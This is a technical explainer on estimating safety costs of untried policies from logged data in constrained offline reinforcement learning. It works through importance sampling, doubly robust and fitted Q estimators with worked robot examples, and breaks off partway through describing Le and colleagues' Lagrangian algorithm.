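# Off-policy evaluation of safety costs in constrained batch policy learning, and why early methods needed discrete actions

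## What does it mean to learn a policy from logged data under a safety limit?

Constrained batch policy learning is a branch of reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn good sequences of decisions from experience. The goal is to find a decision rule that earns a high reward while keeping some expected cost, such as the number of crashes, under a fixed limit. "Batch" means that the learner has only a fixed set of records of past decisions and cannot experiment; newer papers mostly use the term "offline". Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, give autonomous driving, healthcare and robotics as natural uses, because trial and error is risky or expensive in these fields and records already exist. A good simulator would remove much of the difficulty, but accurate ones are hard to build when patients, students or customers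 are part of the environment, as Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*.

The limit is the hard part because nobody has run the newly learned rule, which differs from the rules that produced the records. Its cost has to be estimated from data about how those other rules behaved. Researchers call this task off-policy evaluation.

### The formal problem

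At each step, a decision-maker (the agent) observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to the next state s′. A policy π gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The set-up is a Markov decision process if the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost c at each step, which is positive when something unwanted happens, and a limit κ on how much cost a policy may accumulate.

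*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) presents its method as the first for the batch version of this problem. In one small test case, an agent crosses a frozen lake laid out as an eight-by-eight grid. The state is the square the agent stands on, and the actions are the four compass moves. Reaching the goal earns the reward, and stepping into a hole in the ice incurs a safety cost of 1. Either event ends the episode, one complete run from start to finish.

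To compare policies, one adds up the rewards and the costs over an episode and takes the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce:

V_r(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

V_c(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. At γ = 0.99 a crash at step 100 counts for about 0.37 of a crash at the start. Discounting keeps the sums finite when a process never ends, and for short episodes one can set γ = 1 and drop it. The problem is then:

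maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ.

Papers state the same underlying problem with different notation and sign conventions. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write r, c and κ much as above. Le and colleagues minimise an objective cost c and keep further costs g under limits τ. Ko and colleagues reverse the sign, so safety signals are rewards that must stay above a threshold.

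In a batch problem, the learner works from n logged records of the form (s, a, r, c, s′), in which the logging policy π_b chose the actions. The logging policy is often a mixture, say of several drivers or of successive versions of a program. The resulting data distribution is μ, so μ(s, a) is the share of records with action a in state s. Theorists usually assume that the records are independent draws from μ, which Jiang and Xie call a simplification because consecutive steps of one episode depend on each other.

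Le and colleagues let the designer define the safety cost after the data are collected, as long as the data contain enough to compute it, so a log kept for billing could be used to study braking. They also explicitly allow data from policies that break the safety limit, and the learner learns about holes from the episodes that ended in one. Training on such records endangers nobody, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) observe in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but deploying the learned policy can.

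### Why nobody can simply check the limit on the data

Constrained optimisation is routine in ordinary machine learning, but there the objective and the constraint can both be measured directly from the data, unlike in batch policy learning. For example, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), which inspired the method of Le and colleagues, describes how to train a classifier that makes few errors while meeting a fairness condition, such as approving loans at similar rates in two groups. One can count the errors and the approvals in each group by running the classifier over the records.

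This works because any classifier can be tested on every record, since an applicant's features, group and true label stay the same whatever the classifier outputs. According to Jiang and Xie, the error rate measured on n records for a classifier fixed in advance lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true rate, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 records and 95% confidence, that is about 1.4 percentage points. The formula does not depend on which classifier, if any, was in use when the records were made.

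A log records the outcomes of only the actions that were taken. If a car was driven at 30 km/h and a new policy would have chosen 60, running that policy over the log reveals its choice but not what would have happened. The problem grows over many steps because actions affect which states come next. Suppose the logging policy keeps a car in the middle of its lane and the new policy cuts corners. After two bends, the new policy has the car at positions and angles that the logging policy never reached, and from then on the log may have no relevant records, however long it is.

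### Coverage

Coverage is the name for how well the logged data include the states and actions that a candidate policy would reach and choose. A standard way to measure it starts from the candidate's occupancy, the share of its (discounted) time that it spends on each state-action pair:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(s_t = s, a_t = a under π).

Ko and colleagues, like many theorists, then take the largest ratio of occupancy to data:

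C^π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

A value of 1 means that the data match the candidate's own behaviour exactly. A value of 100 means that some situation occurs a hundred times as often under the candidate as in the data. The ratio is infinite if the candidate ever does something that never appears in the data. Coverage therefore depends on both the dataset and the candidate, so a log that is excellent for evaluating one policy can be useless for another.

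Collecting more data from the same logging policy does not change the ratio. It adds records of rare cases, but cases with zero probability under that policy remain missing. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of what learning algorithms can provably achieve, describes this dependence on the logging policy for coverage as the main difference from online learning, where the agent can explore for itself. Steier adds that when the ratio is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

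Further assumptions can help a lot, though. Jiang and Xie show that when a cost or reward estimate is linear in a few known features, the data only have to cover the relevant directions among those features, and an estimate can be sound even where the raw ratio is infinite. The estimate's accuracy then depends on how well the linearity assumption holds.

The strongest theoretical condition on the data is that they cover every policy the learner might consider. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, notes that the amount of data required can then depend on the number of states and become enormous, so it adopts the milder condition that the data cover a single good policy. This milder condition is harder to use in constrained learning. Ko and colleagues explain that a method that repeatedly adjusts the weight on the safety cost must evaluate that cost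 for each policy it produces along the way, including poorly covered ones that it later discards.

### Three things people call a safety constraint

So far, "safe" has meant that the expected total cost stays under κ. Wachi and colleagues count seven formulations of safety in the literature, and readers who confuse them can easily think a guarantee is stronger than it is. Besides the limit on expected total cost, the two that matter most are a limit on the probability of any failure during an episode (a joint chance constraint) and a constraint that must hold at every step.

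An expected total is an average over episodes, so it can meet a limit that many individual episodes exceed. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, whose energy use before the next charging station has to stay below what is in the battery. Suppose the battery holds 40 kWh and a route policy uses 30 kWh on half its trips and 48 kWh on the other half. The average is 39 kWh, which meets the limit, but the car runs out of energy on half its trips. The driver wants a bound on the probability of running out.

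A limit on expected total cost is also a limit on the probability of failure if the cost is 1 at a failure and 0 otherwise, a failure ends the episode, and γ = 1. The total cost of an episode is then 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so the average total cost is the probability of failure, and V_c(π) ≤ κ means that the policy fails in at most a fraction κ of episodes. Le and colleagues read their frozen-lake limit of 0.1 this way, as an acceptable probability of falling in. This reading is exact only without discounting. In their formal problem γ is below 1, so a late fall adds less than 1 to the total cost.

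If a failure doesn't end the episode, the expected cost may not equal the probability of failure. Suppose one policy leaves the safe region in 1 episode in 1,000 but stays outside for 50 steps, and another leaves it in 50 episodes in 1,000 for one step each. Both have an expected cost of 0.05, but their probabilities of failure are 0.001 and 0.05. The expected cost is still an upper bound on the probability of failure. Boole's inequality says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected undiscounted number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this to show that a limit on the expected count is a conservative substitute for a limit on the probability. It can be very conservative. A limit of 0.01 on the count would reject the first policy, even though it fails in only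 1 episode in 1,000.

An average over time can also hide how many episodes include a safety violation. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) shows that a high average probability of being in the safe region is necessary but not sufficient for staying safe throughout an episode. A policy that spends exactly one step of every 100-step episode outside the region is safe 99% of the time, yet every episode includes a violation.

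Discounting also makes late failures count for less. At γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to crash at step 200, and never before, has an expected cost of only 0.13. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much discounting weakens a probability guarantee. They start from a limit on expected cost which, without discounting, ensures that the chance of any unsafe step is at most δ. Discounting both sides of that limit raises the guaranteed ceiling from δ to δ times the average of γ⁻ᵗ over the steps of the episode. For 101 steps and γ = 0.99, that factor is about 1.72, so a nominal 5% becomes 8.6%. A tighter limit restores the original figure but makes the policy more conservative. Even then, the cost limit implies the probability limit but not the reverse, so Mestres and colleagues stress that the two "are not equivalent".

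The usual form of the per-step requirement is the strictest kind of safety limit, because it must hold with probability 1. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of a forbidden event fails it. Wachi and colleagues note that such constraints tend to lower the reward, and that the choice of constraint should depend on how much safety the application needs.

Most offline research limits the expected total cost. Five of the six offline methods in the table compiled by Wachi and colleagues do this. The formulation is mathematically convenient because V_c has the same form as V_r, so methods built for rewards work for costs with little change. Whether it matches what a hospital or a car maker means by safe depends on how the cost is defined.

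### A robot with three speeds

In an invented example, a delivery robot makes one decision per journey, choosing a slow, medium or fast speed. Faster journeys earn more reward. A crash has a safety cost of 1 and ends the journey. There is no discounting, and the limit κ is 0.005, or one crash in 200 journeys. The log holds 10,000 journeys.

| Speed | Probability under the logging policy | True crash probability | Expected journeys in the log | Expected crashes in the log |
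|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.60 | 0.0005 | 6,000 | 3 |
| Medium | 0.39 | 0.001 | 3,900 | 3.9 |
| Fast | 0.01 | 0.02 | 100 | 2 |

The learner is given the log but not the column of true crash probabilities. Overall, the logging policy crashes on 0.089% of journeys, well below the limit. The candidate policy, which always drives fast, has a true expected cost of 0.02, four times the limit. Because a journey can have at most one crash, this is also the policy's probability of crashing on a journey.

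None of the three speeds would satisfy a requirement that no journey ever crash, but the expected-cost limit allows some fast driving. A policy that drives fast on 21% of journeys and at medium speed on the rest has an expected cost of 0.00499 and passes. The limit applies to the fleet's average, so each fast journey still carries a 2% risk of a crash, however slowly the other robots drive.

The coverage ratio is 1/0.60, or about 1.7, for the policy "always slow" and 1/0.01 = 100 for the candidate. Only about 100 of the 10,000 logged journeys give direct evidence about the candidate. One could use the other 9,900 by assuming that crash risk rises in a straight line from slow to medium to fast. But even with the true risks at the two lower speeds, this assumption would predict a risk of 0.0015 for fast driving, which is well under the limit and too low by a factor of thirteen.

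## How is the cost of an untried policy estimated?

Estimators of a candidate policy's cost differ mainly in what they assume. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four families. Importance sampling reweights the logged outcomes. Model-based methods learn a model of the environment and simulate the candidate policy in it. Value-based methods learn the candidate's Q-function, Q(s, a), the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Doubly robust methods combine importance weights with a learned Q-function or model.

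An estimator's error comes from bias and variance. Bias is the average error over all the logs the logging policy could have produced, and variance measures how much the estimate would change from one such log to another. More data reduces the variance but may leave the bias unchanged.

### Importance sampling

Suppose an episode lasts T steps. The candidate policy π produces a particular trajectory τ, meaning one full sequence of states and actions, with probability

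p_π(τ) = P(s₀) · Π π(a_t | s_t) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t),

where Π multiplies over all the steps. The probability under the logging policy π_b has the same form. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so when one divides the two probabilities, everything about the environment cancels:

w(τ) = p_π(τ) / p_{π_b}(τ) = Π π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t).

This ratio is the importance weight. Write C(τ) for the total cost of the trajectory, c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ and so on. Then

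V_c(π) = Σ p_π(τ) C(τ) = Σ p_{π_b}(τ) w(τ) C(τ) = E[ w(τ) C(τ) ],

where the last average is over episodes of the logging policy. The estimate is therefore the mean of weight times cost over the n logged episodes.

Importance sampling needs no model of the environment. Its estimate is unbiased if the analyst knows the probability with which the logging policy chose each action, and if that policy had some chance of taking any action the candidate policy might take. When human drivers produced the log, the analyst has to estimate these probabilities, and errors in them bias the result.

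For the robot, a fast journey has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and every other journey has a weight of 0. If the log has 10,000 journeys, of which 100 were fast and 2 of those fast ones ended in a crash, the estimate is 2 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.02, which is the true value.

A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of observed costs, so it stays within their range, while the ordinary estimate can fall outside it. If the log happened to contain 120 fast journeys and all of them crashed, ordinary importance sampling would estimate the crash probability as 1.2, and the self-normalised version would estimate it as 1. However, self-normalising introduces a bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

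### Why long episodes defeat the weights

The robot made one decision per journey. Suppose instead that an episode has 20 steps with two actions available at each. The logging policy picks each action with equal probability, and the candidate is deterministic. An episode is informative only if all 20 random choices match the candidate's, which happens on average once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes. A matching episode gets a weight of 1,048,576, and all the others get 0.

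The estimator is still unbiased, but that can be of little use. With a million logged episodes, there is a 39% chance that none matches the candidate policy. If none does, the estimated safety cost is exactly zero, however dangerous the policy is, and the self-normalised estimate is undefined (0/0).

Small differences between policies also compound over many steps. Suppose the logging policy is again 50/50 but the candidate picks the first action with probability 0.6 in every state. The average squared weight is 1.04 for one step, and because weights multiply across steps, it is 1.04²⁰⁰ ≈ 2,550 for 200 steps. Dividing the number of episodes by this figure gives the approximate effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would give about the same precision. Ten thousand episodes therefore have an effective sample size of about four.

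Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named this exponential growth the "curse of horizon" in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. They note that self-normalised weights often reduce the variance but cannot in general avoid its exponential dependence on the horizon.

Per-decision importance sampling removes some unnecessary variance. An action cannot affect costs that came before it, so the cost at step t only needs the ratios up to step t:

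V_c(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ · w_{0:t} · c_t ].

Here w_{0:t} is the product of the ratios from step 0 to step t. The estimate remains unbiased. In the 20-step example, half of the episodes now contribute to the estimate of the first step's cost, and one in 32 contributes at the fifth step. An episode still contributes at the last step only if all 20 actions match. The gain is therefore large when costs come early and small when the only cost is a crash near the end.

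### Correcting a prediction with the weights

Doubly robust estimation starts from a prediction and uses the weights only to correct it. Let Q̂ be an estimated Q-function and V̂(s) its average over the actions that the candidate would take in s. The estimate for one episode is

V̂(s₀) + Σ γᵗ · w_{0:t} · [ c_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ].

The bracket compares what happened at step t with what Q̂ predicted. The estimate is accurate if either Q̂ or the weights are right, which is why the method is called doubly robust. If Q̂ is right, the brackets average to zero and leave its prediction unchanged on average, even with wrong weights. If the weights are right, the weighted brackets cancel the errors of Q̂ on average.

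The robot is an example of the second case. The straight-line prediction for fast driving was 0.0015, which is far too low. The robot crashed on two of the 100 fast journeys, so the correction is 1 − 0.0015 for each of those two and −0.0015 for each of the other 98. Multiplying these corrections by their weight of 100, adding them up and dividing by the 10,000 journeys in the log gives a total correction of 0.0185. Adding this to the prediction of 0.0015 gives an estimate of 0.02.

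*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) extended this idea to problems with many steps and showed that the variance can reach the theoretical lower bound in certain cases. When Q̂ is accurate, the bracketed terms are small, so large weights add little variance. But the weights are still products over the whole episode, and the variance grows much as before if Q̂ is poor or the environment is very random.

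*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) introduced a version of the doubly robust estimator with self-normalised weights, and another estimator called MAGIC. In the paper's tests, MAGIC performed about as well as a purely model-based estimate where that was the best choice, and matched or beat earlier estimators elsewhere.

### Weighting states instead of episodes

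An expected total cost depends only on how often the policy visits each state and what it does there. The order of events does not matter. With the occupancy d^π and the data distribution μ from the discussion of coverage,

V_c(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E_μ[ d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a) · c(s, a) ].

Each record now has a single weight, regardless of the episode's length. This weight is the ratio whose maximum defines the coverage coefficient C^π.

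Liu and colleagues illustrate the possible gain with states arranged in a circle. The logging policy usually steps clockwise, and the candidate steps anticlockwise just as often. If each policy takes its usual step 90% of the time, the average squared weight of a 20-step trajectory is about 1.5 × 10¹⁸. But by symmetry, both policies spend the same share of their time in any given state, so each record needs only the ratio for its own action, which is 9 or 1/9. The average squared weight is then 8.1 for any length of trajectory.

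In most problems the visit frequencies differ by an unknown amount, so the method has to estimate the state ratio v(s), which is the candidate's share of time in s divided by the logging policy's. In the undiscounted case, Liu and colleagues use a balance condition. The average of v(s) · π(a | s)/π_b(a | s) over all logged transitions that arrive in a state s′ must equal v(s′). This is because a policy visits s′ more often when it spends more time in the states that lead to s′ and more often takes the actions that lead there.

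With many states, a log rarely contains two transitions into exactly the same s′, so one cannot compute these averages separately for each state. Liu and colleagues instead multiply the imbalance by a test function f(s′) and average over the whole log. They then search for the v that minimizes the largest imbalance over a large set of test functions. These functions can be represented by a neural network trained to maximize the imbalance, or come from a family for which the maximum has a closed-form formula. The final estimate of reward or cost is sound if the set of test functions includes the candidate policy's true value function.

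The variance no longer multiplies over steps, but v can introduce bias. Zhao and colleagues caution that such ratios are hard to estimate and can be unstable in practice. Adding a value function is again a partial remedy. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines the state ratio with a value function, so that the estimate is accurate if either one is.

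### Fitted Q evaluation

Le and colleagues needed cost estimates for policies on long driving tasks and proposed fitted Q evaluation, which uses no importance weights at all. It relies on the fact that the candidate's Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ c + γQ(s′, π(s′)) ].

The expected cost from the current step onward is the immediate cost plus the expected cost from the next state, where the candidate policy chooses the action. The method turns this equation into a series of ordinary regressions.

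1. Start with any function Q₀, for example zero everywhere.
2. For each logged record (s, a, c, s′), compute the target y = c + γQ_{k−1}(s′, π(s′)). The next state comes from the log, and the next action comes from the candidate.
3. Fit a function Q_k that predicts y from (s, a) with the smallest average squared error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k = K, then average Q_K(s₀, π(s₀)) over the starting states.

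If the candidate chooses at random, its average over actions replaces the single value Q_{k−1}(s′, π(s′)). The analyst does not need the logging probabilities.

A second invented example shows where the information comes from. The robot now makes two decisions per journey, fast or slow at the depot and fast or slow on the next stretch of road, and γ = 1. After a fast start the next stretch is icy with probability 0.1. After a slow start the robot arrives later in the evening, and the probability is 0.2. Driving fast on ice causes a crash with probability 0.2, and nothing else causes one. The logging policy drives fast 10% of the time at each decision. A log of 10,000 journeys would on average contain:

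| Records in the log | After a fast start | After a slow start |
|---|---|---|
| Journeys | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Reached an icy stretch | 100 | 1,800 |
| Drove fast on the ice | 10 | 180 |
| Crashed | 2 | 36 |

The candidate drives fast both times. The first round of regression starts from Q₀ = 0, so it estimates only immediate costs. Of the 190 records of fast driving on ice, 38 ended in a crash, so Q₁(ice, fast) = 0.2. Nobody crashes at the depot, so Q₁(depot, fast) = 0. In the second round, the 1,000 fast starts get new targets, 0.2 for the 100 that reached ice and 0 for the other 900. Their average is 0.02, which is the candidate's true expected cost. Each round extends the prediction one step further ahead.

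Importance sampling gives the same estimate from much less data. It uses only the 100 journeys that were fast at both decisions, two of which crashed. Its standard error is about 0.014, compared with about 0.0035 for fitted Q evaluation, which also uses the 36 crashes from journeys that began slowly.

Those crashes are relevant only if the state "icy stretch" includes everything that affects the risk. Suppose robots reach the ice faster after a fast start, the log does not record their arrival speed, and the crash probability is 0.2 after a fast start but 0.05 after a slow one. Fitted Q evaluation would pool the 190 records, which include about 11 crashes, and estimate the candidate's cost at 0.0058, less than a third of the true 0.02. Importance sampling over whole journeys would still be unbiased because it never mixes the two groups.

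### The 2019 error bound

Le and colleagues proved how far the estimate can be from the truth. In the notation used here, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|V_c(π) − V̂_c(π)| ≤ γ^{1/2}/(1 − γ)^{3/2} · ( √β_μ · (2d_F + ε) + 2γ^{K/2} · C̄/(1 − γ)^{1/2} ).

C̄ is the largest total cost an episode can have. The factor in front grows with the horizon and is about 995 at γ = 0.99.

The coefficient β_μ measures coverage. It is a weighted sum, over the number of steps m, of the highest ratio between the probability of being at some state-action pair after m steps and that pair's share of the data. The maximum is taken over every possible sequence of policies, while C^π concerns only the candidate, so a bound on β_μ is a stricter condition. Le and colleagues show, for example, that β_μ is at most L·M if no state is ever more than L times as likely as in the data and the logging policy takes every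 action with a probability above 1/M.

The term d_F is the approximation error of the function class F, the set of functions the regression can choose from. It is the largest error, over all functions in F, that remains when the function's exact Bellman update is approximated by the closest function in F. It is zero if F is closed under the update, meaning that every updated function is still in F. More data do not reduce d_F. Le and colleagues point out that in general one cannot estimate it either, although a sufficiently flexible class can make it small.

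The sample error ε comes from the log being finite. The required number of records n grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as much data. In earlier analyses of related methods, n grew in proportion to 1/ε⁴. The required n also grows with a measure of the complexity of the class F, so a more flexible class needs more records.

The last term is the error left after K rounds of regression. It falls exponentially with K, so running more rounds can make it as small as desired.

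The bound shows which quantities matter but is far too loose to check a real safety limit. With γ = 0.99, a crash cost of 1 that ends the episode, β_μ = 60 and a perfectly closed class, an error below 0.01 requires ε of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The number of records needed is then about 1/ε², or 6 × 10¹¹, and the theorem's constants raise it further. Analysts who need a certified figure use other kinds of confidence bounds.

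The choice of F is a compromise, because a class rich enough to be nearly closed may need too much data. Zhao and colleagues study logs with more recorded features than episodes. They assume that the Q-function is a sum of smooth functions, each of one feature, and that only a few features matter. Their error bound grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, and it becomes small if there are many episodes or very long ones. They derive the bound for two actions and say that it extends to any finite number.

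### What goes wrong without coverage or closure

Le and colleagues use a combination lock to show the role of coverage. The lock has N states in a row and two actions: R moves one state forward, and L returns to the start. The reward is in the last state, and the candidate policy always chooses R. If the logging policy chooses L half the time and N is 21, an attempt reaches the last state with probability 1 in 1,048,576, as in the 20-step example. If the logging policy's probability of choosing L stays above some fixed level, the number of episodes needed to reach the last state grows exponentially with N.

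Fitted Q evaluation therefore avoids the curse of horizon only where the log contains the relevant states, as it does in the circle but not in the lock. If the lock's last state held a crash instead of a reward, the candidate policy would be certain to crash, but the log would probably contain no crashes. The regression would then have to extrapolate from recorded costs that were all zero, and it would most likely predict a cost of zero.

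Lack of closure can ruin an estimate even with unlimited data. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) gives an example with seven states and a function class with one adjustable coefficient. The class contains the correct value function. The ratios reported in the paper imply that one state accounts for about 79% of the candidate's time but only 5% of the data. The regression fits the other 95% of the data, and the single coefficient carries the resulting error over to that state. Each round multiplies the error in the coefficient by 2.103, so after ten rounds it is about 1,700 times its initial size.

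Another algorithm might handle that example, but none can handle every case of this kind. Wang, Foster and Kakade proved that even when the true Q-function is linear in known features and the data cover all feature directions, every estimator will, on some problems, need a number of records that grows exponentially with the horizon. A guarantee of accurate estimates from fewer records therefore needs a further condition, such as closure.

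### Replacing closure with a condition on the ratio

Van der Laan and Kallus propose fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation, which drops the closure requirement by estimating the ratio d^π/μ instead of the Q-function. The method starts with a weight of 1 on every record. In each round, it moves the weighted records one step forward, using the logged next state and an action drawn from the candidate policy. It then mixes in starting states, which make up a share 1 − γ of the mixture, and fits new weights that make the log resemble this mixture.

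Each exact update multiplies the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and true distributions by at most γ. The fitting step uses the same divergence, so it does not undo this progress. In fitted Q evaluation, the Bellman update is stable when errors are weighted by how often the candidate policy visits each state and action, but the regression weights them by how often each appears in the logged data. Fitted Q evaluation needs closure because of this mismatch.

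The new method requires the true ratio, but not the intermediate ratios, to be in the chosen class or close to it. This is still a substantial assumption, and van der Laan and Kallus concede that the ratio may be harder to estimate than the Q-function when overlap is weak or policies are nearly deterministic. They also require coverage, and the ratio must be positive wherever there are data and cannot be too extreme. The result doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound, which applies when no such assumption is made about the ratio.

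The weights are practical for constrained learning because one set works for the reward and every safety cost. They can also be used in a doubly robust estimate, whose error is then at most proportional to the product of the errors in the ratio and the Q-function. In the seven-state example, using them as regression weights for fitted Q evaluation reduces the multiplier from 2.103 to 0.801, so the errors shrink toward zero.

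When the data don't cover everything the candidate policy does, a variant of the method counts only what happens before the candidate first reaches a state-action pair outside the data. For rewards that are never negative, this gives a cautious lower bound. A safety cost needs an upper bound instead, because leaving out the time after that point makes the policy look safer. Assuming the maximum cost for all the omitted time gives such a bound. If 3% of the candidate's discounted time is omitted and the cost per step is at most 1, the average cost per step could be up to 0.03 higher than the estimate.

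### How the estimators compare in tests

Le and colleagues tested how well fitted Q evaluation estimates the constraint cost of a fixed policy. They compared it with per-decision importance sampling, Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimator, and Thomas and Brunskill's self-normalised version of that estimator. They drew random subsets containing from 10% to 100% of the logged transitions and ran 30 trials at each size.

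On the frozen lake, with a log of 5,000 episodes, fitted Q evaluation was about as good as the two doubly robust methods, and its estimate came close to the true value as the subsets approached the full log. The second test was a car-racing game with 12 possible actions and a 96 by 96 pixel colour image as the state. With about 94,000 transitions from 1,500 episodes, fitted Q evaluation was clearly more accurate than the other three methods. This fits the theory, because the other methods multiply weights over every step of an episode, and episodes in this log average about 63 steps.

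However, the evidence is narrow, because the method's developers ran the tests themselves and used one selected policy in each environment. Costs were also frequent in both tests. On the lake, the logging policy had an expected cost of about 0.13 from falling into holes. In the racing test, the costs were braking and distance from the centre of the lane, which a log records at nearly every step. Neither test shows how well the method estimates the probability of a rare crash.

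Voloshin, Le, Jiang and Yue later compared many estimators across a range of environments and found that none was best overall. The best choice depended on factors such as the horizon and how much the evaluated policy differed from the one that collected the data. In 2021, Fu and colleagues released a collection of policies and datasets for testing estimators on high-dimensional control tasks.

A more recent comparison, by van der Laan and Kallus, includes a problem with continuous states and actions, in which the true Q-function is in the function class but the class is not closed. They ran it 300 times at each of five log sizes. Besides their own method and fitted Q evaluation with a linear function class, they tested three that use worst-case test functions in the manner of Liu and colleagues. Minimax weight learning and DualDICE estimate occupancy ratios, and a method abbreviated MQL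 estimates the Q-function. With 10,000 transitions, the typical errors (root mean square) were:

| Method | What it estimates | Error in the policy's value |
|---|---|---|
| MQL | Q-function | 0.025 |
| Fitted Q evaluation with occupancy weights | Both | 0.052 |
| Minimax weight learning | Occupancy ratio | 0.319 |
| Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation | Occupancy ratio | 0.428 |
| DualDICE | Occupancy ratio | 0.543 |
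| Linear fitted Q evaluation | Q-function | 41,800 |

Of the three methods that estimate the ratios directly, the new method estimated them most accurately, but minimax weight learning had a smaller error in the policy's value. Both estimated the value much less accurately than the two best methods, which fit a Q-function. The very large error in the last row comes from a problem that van der Laan and Kallus designed to make the linear version of fitted Q evaluation unstable, while the class of ratios contained the true ratio. This example proves that fitted Q evaluation can fail badly even when its function class contains the true Q-function, but it does not show how often that happens with the flexible neural networks that Le and colleagues used.

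## How did the first method combine cost estimates with policy learning?

Fitted Q evaluation estimates the cost of a given policy. To find a good policy within a cost limit, Le and colleagues put this estimator inside a loop that learns a policy, estimates its reward and safety cost, and then adjusts the penalty on that cost for the next round. They adapted the loop from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, replacing direct counts on the data with off-policy estimates.

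### A price on safety cost

The method starts from the Lagrangian, which moves the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ · (V_c(π) − κ).

The Lagrange multiplier λ is zero or positive and sets the weight on safety cost. A policy over the limit gets a penalty of λ for each unit of excess, and a policy under the limit gets a bonus at the same rate. If there are several limits, each has its own multiplier.

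When λ is fixed, the term λκ is the same for every policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc as the reward at each step. Any batch method can then learn the policy, and the remaining task is to find the right λ. Le and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an optimal policy for the constrained problem also maximises L for some value of λ.

Knowing that value is still not enough. Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for a slow journey, 2 for a medium one and 4 for a fast one, with the same crash probabilities as before (0.0005, 0.001 and 0.02) and the same limit of 0.005. Medium and fast driving are equally good when 2 − 0.001λ = 4 − 0.02λ, which gives λ ≈ 105.3. If λ is any lower, the best policy is always to drive fast, which breaks the limit. If λ is slightly higher, the best policy is always to drive at medium speed, which uses only a fifth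 of the permitted risk. A learner that returns a single speed therefore can't reach a crash probability of exactly 0.005, whatever the value of λ.

### Why the method mixes policies

The best solution for the robot is the mixture from the first example, with about 21% fast journeys and the rest at medium speed. It earns 2.42 per journey, compared with 2 for "always medium", the best single speed that the limit allows.

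To run a mixture, the agent draws one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The mixture's expected cost and reward are therefore the weighted averages of its members' expected costs and rewards. This would not generally be true if the agent drew a new policy at every step, because it would reach different states.

Because of this averaging, L is linear in the mixture weights, and the order of optimisation stops mattering:

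max over π of min over λ of L(π, λ) = min over λ of max over π of L(π, λ).

The left side is the constrained problem, because the minimum over λ is minus infinity for a policy that breaks the limit and equals the policy's reward if it meets the limit. The right side is the problem of finding λ. Their equality is called strong duality. It fails for the robot's three single speeds, where the left side is 2 and the right side is 2.42, but holds once mixtures are allowed. It also requires some policy to be strictly below the limit. If none is, Le and colleagues suggest raising the limit by a tiny amount.

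### A game between a policy and a price

Strong duality lets us treat the constrained problem as a zero-sum game. The policy player picks π to maximize the Lagrangian L, and the multiplier player picks λ to minimize it. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its choice, and the policy player's mixture of policies solves the constrained problem.

In each round, the policy player computes a best response, which is the policy with the highest L for the current λ. The multiplier player updates λ with a no-regret algorithm, a rule whose average result over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed λ in hindsight.

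Let π̂ be the equal-weight mixture of the policies from all T rounds, and λ̂ the average multiplier. By linearity, L(π̂, λ) is the average of L(π_t, λ) over the rounds. Since the multiplier player has little regret, even the worst multiplier for π̂ gives a value close to the average of L(π_t, λ_t). Since each π_t was a best response to λ_t, no other policy π achieves a better value L(π, λ̂) than that average. Neither player can therefore gain much by deviating alone from π̂ and λ̂, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium. The argument concerns only the averages, so the individual policies and multipliers may never converge.

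Le and colleagues used fitted Q iteration to learn the policies and exponentiated gradient to update the Lagrange multipliers, but the argument holds for any batch learner and any no-regret update rule.

### One round of the algorithm

For a single safety cost, round t has five steps.

1. Run fitted Q iteration on the priced reward. For each record the regression target is y = r − λ_t·c + γ · max over a of Q_{k−1}(s′, a). The new policy π_t takes the action with the highest final Q-value.
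2. Run fitted Q evaluation on π_t twice, once for the reward and once for the safety cost.
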